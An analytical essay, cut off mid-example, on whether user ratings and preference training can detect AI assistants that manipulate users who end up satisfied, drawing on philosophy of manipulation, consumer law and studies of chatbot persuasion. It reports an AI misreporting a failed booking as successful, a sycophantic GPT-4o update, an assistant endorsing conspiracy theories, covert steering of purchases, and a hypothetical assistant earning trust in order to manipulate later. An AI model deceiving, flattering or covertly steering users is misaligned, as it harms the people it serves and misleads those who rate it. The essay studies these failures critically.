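# Can user approval detect manipulation when users end up satisfied with the outcome?

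## The problem of the satisfied but manipulated user

Companies that make AI assistants rely heavily on approval signals, which are records of whether people like what an assistant does, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or a satisfaction score. They use these signals both to train assistants and to judge how well they work. Manipulation is hard to detect from approval signals because a person whom an assistant has manipulated into a decision may be happy with that decision afterwards.

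Take a traveller who books a flight through an assistant. She has picked the flight and is about to pay. At that point the assistant tells her about other travellers: a family who slept on the floor of a closed airport, a man whose hospital bill abroad swallowed his savings. The stories are vivid, and all of them are true. The assistant presents travel insurance as part of the same step as the payment, so no separate moment comes at which she has to decide whether she wants it. She buys it. The trip goes well, she comes home feeling that the assistant looked after her, and she gives the conversation a thumbs-up. Suppose, finally, that she would have said no if the assistant had described the policy, named the price and asked. (Without that last supposition the stories made no difference, and there is little to discuss.)

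Because the stories were true, anyone who objects has to object to their effect on her. They made her picture disasters but gave her no idea how often such disasters happen, what the policy would pay for, or whether her bank card already covered her. The merged payment step then removed the pause in which she might have asked. The objection is not obviously right, though. Many careful people buy travel insurance, a friend might have told her the same stories, and a vivid example sometimes makes a person take seriously a risk she had been ignoring.

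Each part of the example already exists separately. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, reports that Booking.com has an AI agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. In *How you could end up spending more money on airfares*, Pratley (2025) reported for the consumer group Consumer NZ that airfare websites use design tricks when customers choose a fare type and add insurance. *PersuaRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to persuasive dialogue for selling insurance. In its automatic evaluation, a language model scores from 1 to 5 how effectively the sales agent uses a list of persuasion strategies, which includes appeals to the customer's emotions. None of this is evidence that any travel agent on the market sells insurance the way the example describes.

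### How approval gets into an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training, in which they expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it is not yet an assistant. It could continue a passage about travel insurance in the voice of a sales brochure or a consumer watchdog.

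Post-training turns the model into a helpful assistant. Developers usually begin by training it further on examples of good answers. Then they show people two answers to the same request and ask which one they prefer. Asking a person about every answer the model produces in training would be too slow, so developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer people would pick. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common next step, which is to use the preference model's prediction as the reward in reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

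The insurance stories could survive this process even if no one at the company wants them to. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer the one with the stories, perhaps because it seems caring, the preference model will score such answers higher and the assistant will produce more of them.

Current practice is more mixed than this outline. Developers also write specifications or "constitutions" that set out how an assistant should behave, and train on data generated by other AI models, some of it from those documents. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that a computer can check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions both synthetic data from other models and post-training aimed at the values in the company's constitution. It also mentions crowd workers whose tasks include "preference selection", so the comparisons are still used,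 and Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central role. How much it influences any particular model is mostly unknown outside the companies. A written rule against manipulation would help only if a person or model could recognise when a conversation breaks it, which is the difficulty with the traveller.

Developers measure approval again once real users try a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account, describes how the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users before launch and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Retention figures, which record how many users come back, are also evidence of approval, though weaker evidence than a thumbs-up.

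In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. Among other changes, it added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI launched it because of their response. The update turned out to be markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew it within days and called the launch the wrong decision. User approval had helped both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, and a fault that users enjoy can get through both steps.

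*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) gives three reasons for the industry's growing interest in training on user feedback: user ratings cost the developer nothing, satisfied users are good for business, and ratings allow an assistant to adapt to each person.

### Harm, approval and bypassed deliberation

Arguments about the traveller involve three different questions: whether the decision harmed her, whether she approves of what happened, and whether the assistant's influence bypassed her deliberation, meaning her own weighing of the reasons for and against buying. Much of the confusion comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another. The third question is about manipulation if we define manipulation as influence that changes a decision by bypassing or impairing deliberation. This is a working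 definition, and philosophers have proposed several competing ones.

Small changes to the story are enough to pull the answers apart.

| What happens | Did the decision harm her? | Does she approve? | Did the influence bypass her deliberation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys after the stories, and the trip goes well | Hardly: she paid for cover she never used | Yes | Yes |
| She buys after the stories, falls ill abroad, and the insurer pays | No, she is better off | Yes | Yes |
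| She buys after the stories, then learns that her bank card already covered her | Yes, she paid twice | No | Yes |
| The assistant gives price and cover and asks; she buys, and the trip goes well | Hardly | Yes | No |
| The assistant gives price and cover and asks; she declines, falls ill, and accepts that she took the risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| The assistant gives price and cover and asks; she declines, falls ill, and blames it for not pressing her | Yes | No | No |

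The conversation with the stories is the same in all three outcomes. Whether it harmed her and whether she approves depend on her health and her bank card, which the assistant did not control. How she came to decide was fixed before the plane took off, and nothing that happens on the trip can change it, though some would argue that approving of a decision later can make up for how it was made. A developer who looks only at ratings sees the same thumbs-up from the woman who bought after the stories and the woman who bought after a plain offer.

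Unless a claim is rejected or she makes a discovery like the bank card, almost any outcome will confirm her belief that she was right to buy the insurance. She will be content if the trip goes well and grateful for the payout if it goes badly.

Misplaced approval does not always last this long. In one of the simulated settings that Williams and colleagues built, an assistant tried to make a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. After training on feedback from simulated users, the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. The user gives a high rating because they believe this, but will find out on arriving at the restaurant. Asking for the rating a week later would probably fix this, but it would not help in the traveller's case, because she would still report that she had a nice holiday.

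Ratings of real conversations show a related split. Sharma and colleagues studied consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it had distorted people's beliefs or actions. In some, users had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories that the assistant endorsed, and had acted on them. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, and users rated conversations of this kind more favourably than average. In others, users had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant drafted and regretted it almost immediately ("it wasn't me"). Users rated conversations of this kind well below average. So ratings did fall when users themselves had noticed a problem. The regretted messages also show that harm and disapproval can occur together without a clear bypass, since many of these users had asked for a script and got one.

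### Are there real buyers like this?

The closest experimental match to the traveller is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models. Without telling the participants, they randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search page put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would give. When the chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% did. Because sponsorship was random, a better match between book and reader cannot explain the increase.

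Only 22.3% of the persuasion group reported any bias. Participants who used a chatbot rated their experience and satisfaction higher than those who used search, although they were no more confident that the book suited them. The researchers then offered each participant a choice between the book and one dollar, and the steered participants kept their books about as often as everyone else. Most people in the persuasion groups stood by their choice even after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

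Salvi and colleagues' reading of this as a sign of genuine conviction seems a little strong, since roughly two thirds of participants in every group preferred the dollar. The result does show that steered buyers were no less attached to their books than unsteered ones, so a check on how much people value their purchase would not have identified them. The experiment did not measure deliberation directly, but the tactics most closely associated with success gave a one-sided picture of the other books, by adding caveats to them and describing them flatly. Outright fabrication was rare.

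In a smaller experiment, Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy a clothing item on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those who shopped with a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, and they spent the most when the researchers had told the chatbot to push more expensive items. Amazon's user ratings gave no sign that they got better clothes for the extra money. They did not detect the steering, but they reported lower trust than the search group and found the task harder. Anyone who checked their feedback would have found a poor score, but it would not have been a complaint about manipulation. Even detecting manipulation may not protect users much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who correctly saw that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

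Manipulation can also go undetected in sales figures. A travel company can test two versions of its assistant to see which sells more, but Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that an assistant that talks travellers into a worse, higher-commission package can raise sales as much as one that finds them a better package. Liu instead proposes showing the same traveller the same package twice, once with the sales message and once with bare facts, and counting how often the answer changes. With one of the language models that Liu used to play the travellers, the sales message produced about 7.7 extra acceptances per hundred pairs. It is not known whether real travellers would behave the same way. Unlike a thumbs-up, this design provides a baseline for what the person would have decided without the influence.

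### Why consumer law is a useful comparison

Courts had to deal with satisfied but manipulated buyers long before AI developers did. Most people who buy something under pressure, or because of a cleverly designed form, never complain, because the sum is small, the product works, or they do not notice. Judges and consumer authorities therefore have to assess the seller's practice itself rather than wait for complaints. The chapter *AI and Consumer Protection* describes consumer law as traditionally concerned with consumers' autonomy and self-determination, which is closer to the question about deliberation than to the question about harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 makes a practice's effect on the buyer's decision part of its test. But existing law does not give AI developers a complete test to adopt. Zac and Gal observe that traditional doctrine concentrates on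 false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising, whereas chatbots influence people through framing and through what they choose to show. Liu complains that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, forbids designs that impair "free and informed decisions" without specifying how to test for it. Still, legislators and judges have had to spell out when influence spoils a decision, including in cases where the buyer got what she paid for and was satisfied.

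## What makes influence manipulative, and whether later approval cures it

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but very few think it depends on whether the target ends up pleased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as a kind of trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Nobody nagged or threatened the traveller who bought insurance after hearing frightening stories, so the pressure accounts hardly apply to her case. The other two kinds of account lead to different conclusions about it and would require a tester to check different things.

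### Bypassing reason

In the simplest version, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning entirely, as people imagine hypnosis and subliminal advertising do. The traveller's case does not fit because she did reason, if not very well. She heard about the hospital bill, inferred that she could face one too, and judged the premium worth paying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same literal reading would also exclude guilt trips and peer pressure.

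If we instead count every non-rational influence as manipulation, we catch the traveller's case, but along with it graphic warnings about texting while driving and people who dress up for job interviews. A definition that covers influence which "impairs" reasoning does better, but somebody then has to say which influences impair reasoning and which merely affect it. (The merged payment step comes closer to a true bypass, because it took away the occasion for deciding.)

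### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictures a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting. To act manipulatively is to try to move one of them away from its ideal. In his account, beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones relevant to her situation. Desires should follow what she believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make facts stand out only as much as they matter.

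True statements can do this. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs, so that anxiety will make her give in. Unlike the layoffs, which have nothing to do with the holidays, hospital bills abroad are relevant to travel insurance, so the traveller's case depends on whether the stories gave the danger more weight than it deserved. Vividness alone does not show that they did, since Noggle says that describing starving children in detail, to get someone to give their suffering its proper weight, is not manipulation. If the traveller had been ignoring a serious risk, the stories might have corrected her.

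Noggle considers judging what is deserved by an objective standard, the target's own standard or the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's because he wants manipulation to work like lying. A person who sincerely says something false has not lied, and on his account a person who tries to instil an excessive fear has not acted manipulatively if she sincerely believes the fear is warranted. So a travel agent who tells frightening stories to sell flight insurance is not manipulative if she honestly believes that nobody should board a plane uninsured, but a cynical colleague who tells the same stories is.

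This choice fits AI assistants badly. Noggle makes it partly because at least one person, the influencer, can then always tell whether a manipulative act has occurred. But a language model trained to produce well-liked answers may have nothing like a view about how frightened a traveller should be, and a developer who never thought about the stories has no intention about them either. There might then be no manipulator, even if the transcript matched the cynical agent's pitch word for word.

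The account otherwise requires only an attempt, so the target need not suffer or even change her mind. She may know exactly what is going on, as people often do when someone tempts them. She may also be grateful. In a footnote, Noggle imagines two rivals for a third person's affection at dinner. One mentions a new finding in the other's field, knowing that it will set off a long and annoying monologue about work. This is manipulative even though the talkative rival may be very glad to hear about the finding.

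Anne Barnhill builds on Noggle's definition but makes results relevant again. She adds that the influence must make someone fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically against that person's self-interest, or likely to be in the circumstances. The verdict on the traveller would then depend on whether such purchases usually serve people like her, not on how her own trip went. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, objects that a seller can manipulate you into buying a car you end up enjoying very much. He would allow that this may be justified, but he still calls it manipulation.

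### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is covert, on their view, if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They acknowledge that manipulation can cost people money but think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, so it can harm someone even when the resulting purchase is not a bad one.

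The traveller could see the stories, but not why they appeared at that moment or whether training had favoured them because they led people to buy. If the assistant had added that customers who hear these stories buy more often, it would have hidden much less, and quite possibly would not have made the sale. A defender of the hidden-influence view can therefore count her as manipulated, although saying exactly what was hidden takes some work.

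Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In a case he borrows from Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels out of guilt. Klenk also imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she sees them and does her best to ignore them, but they still make her doubt her plans. In the experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people often followed steering that they had noticed. It therefore seems too optimistic to reply that people who notice an influence can weigh it like any other fact, and that Zaire has at most been swayed by a poor reason.

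Klenk also argues against the view that manipulation must stay hidden. On that view, an attempt does not count as manipulation if the target sees through it, so a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would be a manipulator only if the customer failed to notice. Klenk thinks that whether influence is manipulative should depend on what the influencer does, not on how the target reacts. If he is right, the target's satisfaction is not a good criterion either.

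### Too little reflection, or too little care

Sunstein's own proposal is that influence is manipulative when it does not "sufficiently" engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate, which is a matter of degree. The manipulator must act intentionally, but need not hide the influence or leave the person worse off. The standard is objective, so it depends on whether the influence engaged the chooser's capacities, not on whether the chooser believes it did. In an example close to the traveller's, he writes that manipulators often make an option, such as going without life insurance, vivid and unappealing, when a more neutral description would leave the person freer to weigh it. In another, officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple, when it would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. The warning is accurate, but it frightens people more than the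 absolute figures would.

Sunstein's definition is hard to apply because he deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open. The word keeps the definition from counting a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice as a manipulator, but we still have to decide how much the assistant should have told the traveller about the odds. Sunstein does offer a sign of manipulation, which is that people who discover the full context tend to feel used and ask why they were not allowed to decide for themselves. Ratings from users who don't know that context do not capture this reaction. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he says the definition needs fresh thought because of the rise of AI, algorithms and social media.

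Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. The manipulator may still care a great deal about whether the other person has good reasons. Parents who know why a child should do something, but choose whatever method will get it done, can count as manipulators. So can well-meaning officials who design choices to improve people's health. Klenk does not think that manipulation in this sense is always wrong. *Interpersonal Manipulation* defends a similar view against Noggle's. It argues that manipulators do not aim to make anyone violate norms of belief or emotion, and that any violation is a side effect of how they choose their means.

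This comes close to describing training on approval signals. Such training rewards answers that people tend to like, so it rewards showing users their reasons only to the extent that they like being shown them. In Klenk's terms, the aim would be the user's feeling of satisfaction, and the purchase might be a by-product. It is less clear whether anyone has that aim in the required sense, and Klenk leaves open whether software can itself manipulate or is only a tool for people who do. But an investigator can at least find out what a developer rewarded, which is easier than finding out a model's standard for how frightened a customer should be.

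The stories would then be careless if the developer kept them only because they sell, but not if the developer kept them because they help people see what the policy pays for. The traveller's transcript could be identical in both cases.

| Account of manipulation | Needs a bad result? | Needs a hidden method? | Needs an intention? | Was the traveller manipulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Not by definition | Not if "bypass" is literal |
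| Inducing faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | No | No | Yes, to lead astray | Only if the influencer thought the fear excessive |
| The same, against self-interest | A typical or likely one | No | Not by definition | Depends on whether such purchases usually serve people like her |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reason for choosing the stories counts as hidden |
| Insufficient reflection | No | No | Yes, to influence | Probably |
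| Careless influence | No | No | Yes, to influence, without care for revealing reasons | Depends on why the assistant tells the stories |

None of these verdicts depends on whether she was pleased. Faced with such varied answers, some philosophers give up on a strict definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses and lacking transparency, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill has suggested that in practical work it often matters more to identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. In the traveller's case, those features would be the missing information about how often such disasters happen and the lack of a pause before payment, both of which a tester can look for without settling the definition.

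### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a person can manipulate you while giving you nothing but sound reasons, though most of these accounts suggest otherwise. Manipulators use whatever works, and sometimes good reasons work best. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and need you to trust me by then. In the meantime I give you sensible advice and valid arguments, and I say only things that are true. Then I have to leave the country, and I never tell the lie. You have reasoned well throughout, and your trust in me was never misplaced in practice. Yet if you later read my diary, you could fairly say that I had been manipulating you. In Gorin's other main case, a politician who cares only about climate change argues persuasively for whatever policies are popular, wins office, and then pursues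 emissions policies that most of her voters oppose.

Noggle can reply because his account is based on intentions. The would-be liar is trying to create a false belief, and the lucky departure doesn't change that. The politician leaves out something her voters would want to know, and Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo allows that a manipulator may get people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The cases also fit Klenk's account, since someone who would have used a bad argument just as readily is careless even when the argument is good.

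Gorin also objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to do what the manipulator thinks is right. But Noggle's ideals apply to a person's state of mind as well as to her behaviour, and in a footnote he describes manipulators who bring about a bad state on the way to a good one. For example, an assistant could exaggerate the danger of hospital bills to get someone to buy insurance she really needs. Her fear would be unreasonable even though the purchase was reasonable. Noggle's reply seems right, and it means that a good decision does not show that the influence behind it was acceptable.

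Worryingly, an AI assistant could act like Gorin's liar. It could give a traveller excellent advice on flights for a year so that she will trust it when it recommends insurance. No single conversation would contain anything wrong, and she would rate the assistant highly because its advice was good.

### When approval might be enough

Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, says we should distinguish what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified. Someone who thinks approval is enough can therefore concede that the assistant manipulated the traveller and claim only that this was acceptable because she was glad of it.

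Richard Thaler and Sunstein gave this idea its best-known form in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or much changing what the options cost. It should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and by this criterion she should decide whether to put fruit there based on what diners want for themselves rather than a nutritionist's ideal. Since nobody can present a choice in a perfectly neutral way, the person's own judgement seems the least arrogant standard available.

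Discounting later approval is uncomfortable. It means that a philosopher or a company's safety team can say somebody wronged an adult they have never met, even though she says she is happy with her insurance. John Stuart Mill held that ordinary people know far more about their own good than anyone else can. Sunstein uses this to explain why manipulation tends to make people worse off, since manipulators do not know enough about the people they steer. But outsiders have the same ignorance, so they should be slow to tell contented people that their contentment does not count. Sunstein partly agrees. He writes that, judged by welfare alone, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and genuinely cares about the chooser.

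Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see the wisdom of them. Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) gave later consent a more formal role, arguing that a person can give up her right against coercive interference for her own good by consenting to it, even afterwards. People often judge cases in a similar way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. If she thanked him a year later, few people would want him to apologise, though it would have been better still if he had found another way.

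Carter's argument applies to the traveller only if the assistant acted for her good, which is not obvious if it was selling for a commission or a thumbs-up. Even a benevolent assistant would have to rely on consent given after the influence, which is weaker than consent given beforehand. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. The traveller might likewise have told the assistant at the start that she always puts off buying insurance and wants it to frighten her into buying some. She would then have consented before the stories affected her.

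### Approval that the influence produced

If the stories left the traveller with an exaggerated fear of foreign hospitals, her gratitude for the insurance rests partly on that fear. Dworkin's wager on later approval is unfair if the person making it can also produce that approval. Anyone who accepts Carter's view therefore has to exclude consent produced by the interference itself, or else brainwashing would be justified whenever it was thorough enough.

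Yet we cannot disregard every approval that an influence helped to cause. A child whose parents make her practise the piano may come to love music because of the practice, and her thanks surely count for something. Good teachers also change the standards by which their students later judge the teaching. These cases differ from brainwashing because the approval comes from better understanding rather than from a distorted picture. But how to tell those two apart is the question that the accounts of manipulation were meant to answer. We have to know whether the influence was manipulative before we can say how much the approval is worth, so we cannot rely on approval instead of examining the influence itself.

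Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes another way approval can go wrong. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, meaning that a person's wants adjust to what is possible without her choosing or noticing it. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, and with learning from experience. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, while preferences based on learning tend to last. The traveller's later approval may be adaptive, because she cannot undo the purchase once she has paid and left, and it is more pleasant to think the money bought peace of mind than to think it was wasted.

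Offering her a refund would be a rough test of this. In the e-book experiment, the steered readers were no more likely than the others to swap their book for a dollar, so simple adaptation poorly explains their contentment. They still had a one-sided picture of the other books when the offer came, which might explain it better. The idea of adaptive preferences also needs careful use, because a critic can apply it to almost any contentment, and someone who accepts her situation has not necessarily deceived herself.

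Approval can fail even if nothing has distorted it. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that people often have no settled preference for a designer to respect. A man might take cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. He need not have made any error of reasoning in either case, so correcting his errors would not reveal what he really wants. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2017), Sugden questioned how many of the people targeted by nudges see their choices as mistakes they want help with.

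The traveller may well be like the man at the counter. If the assistant had made her a plain offer, she would have declined it, gone on the trip, and been just as content. If so, her judgement gives no reason to prefer either version of the assistant, and the company can pick the more profitable one and truthfully report that its customers are satisfied.

In his reply, *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018), Sunstein thinks the criterion works where people already know what they want, as when a navigation device helps a driver reach an address, and where they recognise that they lack self-control. He concedes that it gives no unique answer where people would be content with either outcome, or where the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. For those cases he suggests asking directly what promotes their welfare, or finding out what informed people tend to choose when they must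 choose actively. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither relies on the satisfaction of the person who was steered. For the insurance, the second would mean telling travellers the price and the cover, asking whether they want it, and counting how many say yes.

### Approving the process

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman shifted the object of a person's approval to the process by which her desire developed. On his account, the desire is her own only if she did not resist that process when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

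When asked, the traveller says she is glad to have the insurance. Christman's condition concerns whether she finds it acceptable that she came to want it because an assistant told her frightening stories, left out how rarely such things happen, and included the purchase in the payment step. She could easily object to this and still be glad she has the policy. A good holiday or a paid hospital bill is evidence about whether the policy was worth having, but not about whether the assistant sold it to her in an acceptable way.

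A person can consistently object to how they were influenced and still approve of the result. The pianist may resent how her parents made her practise and still want to play, and the traveller could object to the sales method and keep the insurance. Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons* (2009), allows for this more readily because its test is whether a person who reflects on how a trait developed would feel alienated from the trait.

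A thumbs-up does not show which of the two questions she is answering, and she could not answer the one about process without knowing how she was influenced. Christman's condition is also partly hypothetical, since it concerns what she would think if she paid attention. Researchers have begun to approximate this condition by telling people how an assistant influenced them and asking again.

She might also approve of the process, saying that she never reads policy documents, that somebody had to scare her, and that she hopes the assistant does it again next year. If she knows the facts and is thinking clearly, there is a good case for taking her at her word, since any complaint was hers to make. Her answer would work much like advance consent for future trips, but it would not give the developer permission to use the same method on the next customer, who might object strongly.

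But the influence may also have shaped how she judges processes. Months of warm reassurance from an assistant could teach someone to regard steering as care. Christman tries to rule this out by requiring that nothing inhibit her reflection, but then somebody has to judge whether anything did, and her own approval can't settle that because the influence may have shaped it too. Natalie Stoljar similarly argued in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) that a woman who has absorbed oppressive norms may reflect carefully on her preferences, and pass tests like Christman's, while the norms still strongly influence her conclusions. Approval of the process is therefore most informative when the influence was brief and the person can judge it by standards it did not affect. This is probably true of a single conversation at a checkout, but may not be true of an assistant she has consulted every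 day for years.

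## What an approval signal records and what it leaves out

The traveller's thumbs-up could be for the policy, the cheap flight or the assistant's manners. A developer who wants to learn from her approval has to treat it as approval of something in particular, and that differs with each kind of approval signal.

### What each signal attaches to

Some signals attach to a single answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team recorded whether a user gave the last response a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a "love" emoji, wrote feedback on it, or carried on chatting within ten minutes. If the traveller taps thumbs-up when the assistant confirms her booking, this kind of log links her approval to the confirmation, even though the stories came several messages earlier.

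Few users react this way, so some researchers look for approval in what the user types next. *WildReward* (2026) sorts these messages into five levels of satisfaction and treats relevant follow-up questions as a sign of approval. If the traveller asked what would happen if she broke a leg abroad, her question would count in favour of the stories, whether she was curious or scared. Complaints are ambiguous too, because users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback as useful for understanding users but a noisy signal to learn from.

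A satisfaction score usually covers a whole conversation. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) used about 2,100 conversations with an assistant, averaging nearly nine turns, each with one rating from "Very Dissatisfied" to "Very Satisfied". In the traveller's case, one rating would have to cover the flight search, the price, the stories and the payment.

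In a comparison, an annotator judges a pair of answers. Meta's annotators saw a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible responses, and ranked the responses by how engaging they were. An annotator who compares the insurance stories with a plain offer isn't buying insurance or taking a trip, so no decision of hers is at stake. Her one advantage over the traveller is that she can see the plain offer. But if she is asked which answer is more engaging, she should pick the stories even if she disapproves of them.

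Return visits aren't tied to a particular answer. Meta tested each new model for a week and measured "breadth", roughly how regularly the average user engaged, and "depth", how much people engaged if they engaged at all. A traveller who comes back two days later to look for a hotel adds to both, but may have come back only because the assistant is quick.

These signals can agree closely with one another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that "love" reactions correlate with long-term retention. A model trained to predict these reactions forecast how often users would give them, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten past updates. A developer can predict approval this accurately without knowing what users approve of, and the paper warns that the model, used alone, would mainly reward a positive tone.

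### Turning comparisons into a score

To turn comparisons into a reward, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same request, and P(a preferred to b) is the probability that a person picks a. The preference model gives each answer a numerical score, written r(a) and r(b). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, converts the difference between the scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. If a is one point ahead, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, about 88%.

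Developers train the preference model by adjusting it until its scores make the raters' choices likely. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer the stories to the plain offer, the model should learn to score the stories about one point higher. It would learn the same one-point lead whether the raters found the stories caring, gripping or informative, because the formula has no term for their reasons.

In practice the predictions are rough. One of Meta's later preference models agreed with annotators about 75% of the time when they judged existing conversations, and 65% of the time when they judged their own conversations as they were having them. A better fit would not solve the problem, which lies in what people respond to when they choose. The arithmetic itself is sound. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result that if raters see everything that matters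 and choose exactly as the formula assumes, unlimited comparisons would determine every score, except that the same constant could be added to all of them without changing any prediction.

### Why ratings cannot separate two routes

Assume that the traveller's rating depends on the decision she reached, d, and on her state of mind afterwards, m, which includes her beliefs and feelings. We can write this as

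rating = f(d, m)

where f stands for whatever process leads from the decision and the state of mind to a thumbs-up or a score.

There are two routes by which she might come to buy the insurance. The assistant could tell her the price, the cover and the odds, and she could conclude that the policy is worth having. Or it could frighten her and make the insurance part of the payment step. If both routes end in the same d and the same m, then f(d, m) is the same for both. Anything the developer goes on to calculate from the rating will also be the same, because the same input gives the same output. Averaging the ratings will not help, and neither will collecting a million more of them or training a preference model on them. (Real people are less predictable than this, so f should really give the probability of each possible rating. The argument then applies to those probabilities.)

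The two states of mind would never be identical, since someone who has heard about a ruinous hospital bill will probably remember it. But the argument only requires that the differences don't affect her rating.

A preference model is given the conversation itself, including the stories, so it has all the information it would need to score the two routes differently. But developers train it to predict ratings, and if both routes get the same ratings, it can't learn from them that one route is worse. For it to learn that, someone would have to label the routes separately.

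Ratings can also be worse than uninformative. If the frightened traveller, in state of mind m′, is more relieved to have insurance than the informed one, in state m, because she is more afraid, then f(d, m′) is greater than f(d, m). Pressure then gets the higher rating, and training favours it.

Lang and colleagues prove that when a rater cannot see everything an AI does, the feedback can fit more than one set of values, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs. No learning algorithm can then identify the right set without further assumptions. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can use a command that hides error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without that command, so the ratings don't reveal how much the rater would mind its use.

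The traveller's case is harder to fix. A developer could show the software user which command the assistant ran, but the traveller has already seen every word of her conversation. She hasn't seen what she would have done after a plain offer, and no log of her conversation contains that.

### Thirty changed decisions

An example with invented numbers shows how much approval can miss. A company makes a neutral insurance offer to 100 travellers, and 20 buy. It tells the vivid stories to another 100, assigned at random from the same pool, and 50 buy. In each group, 90 people say they are satisfied.

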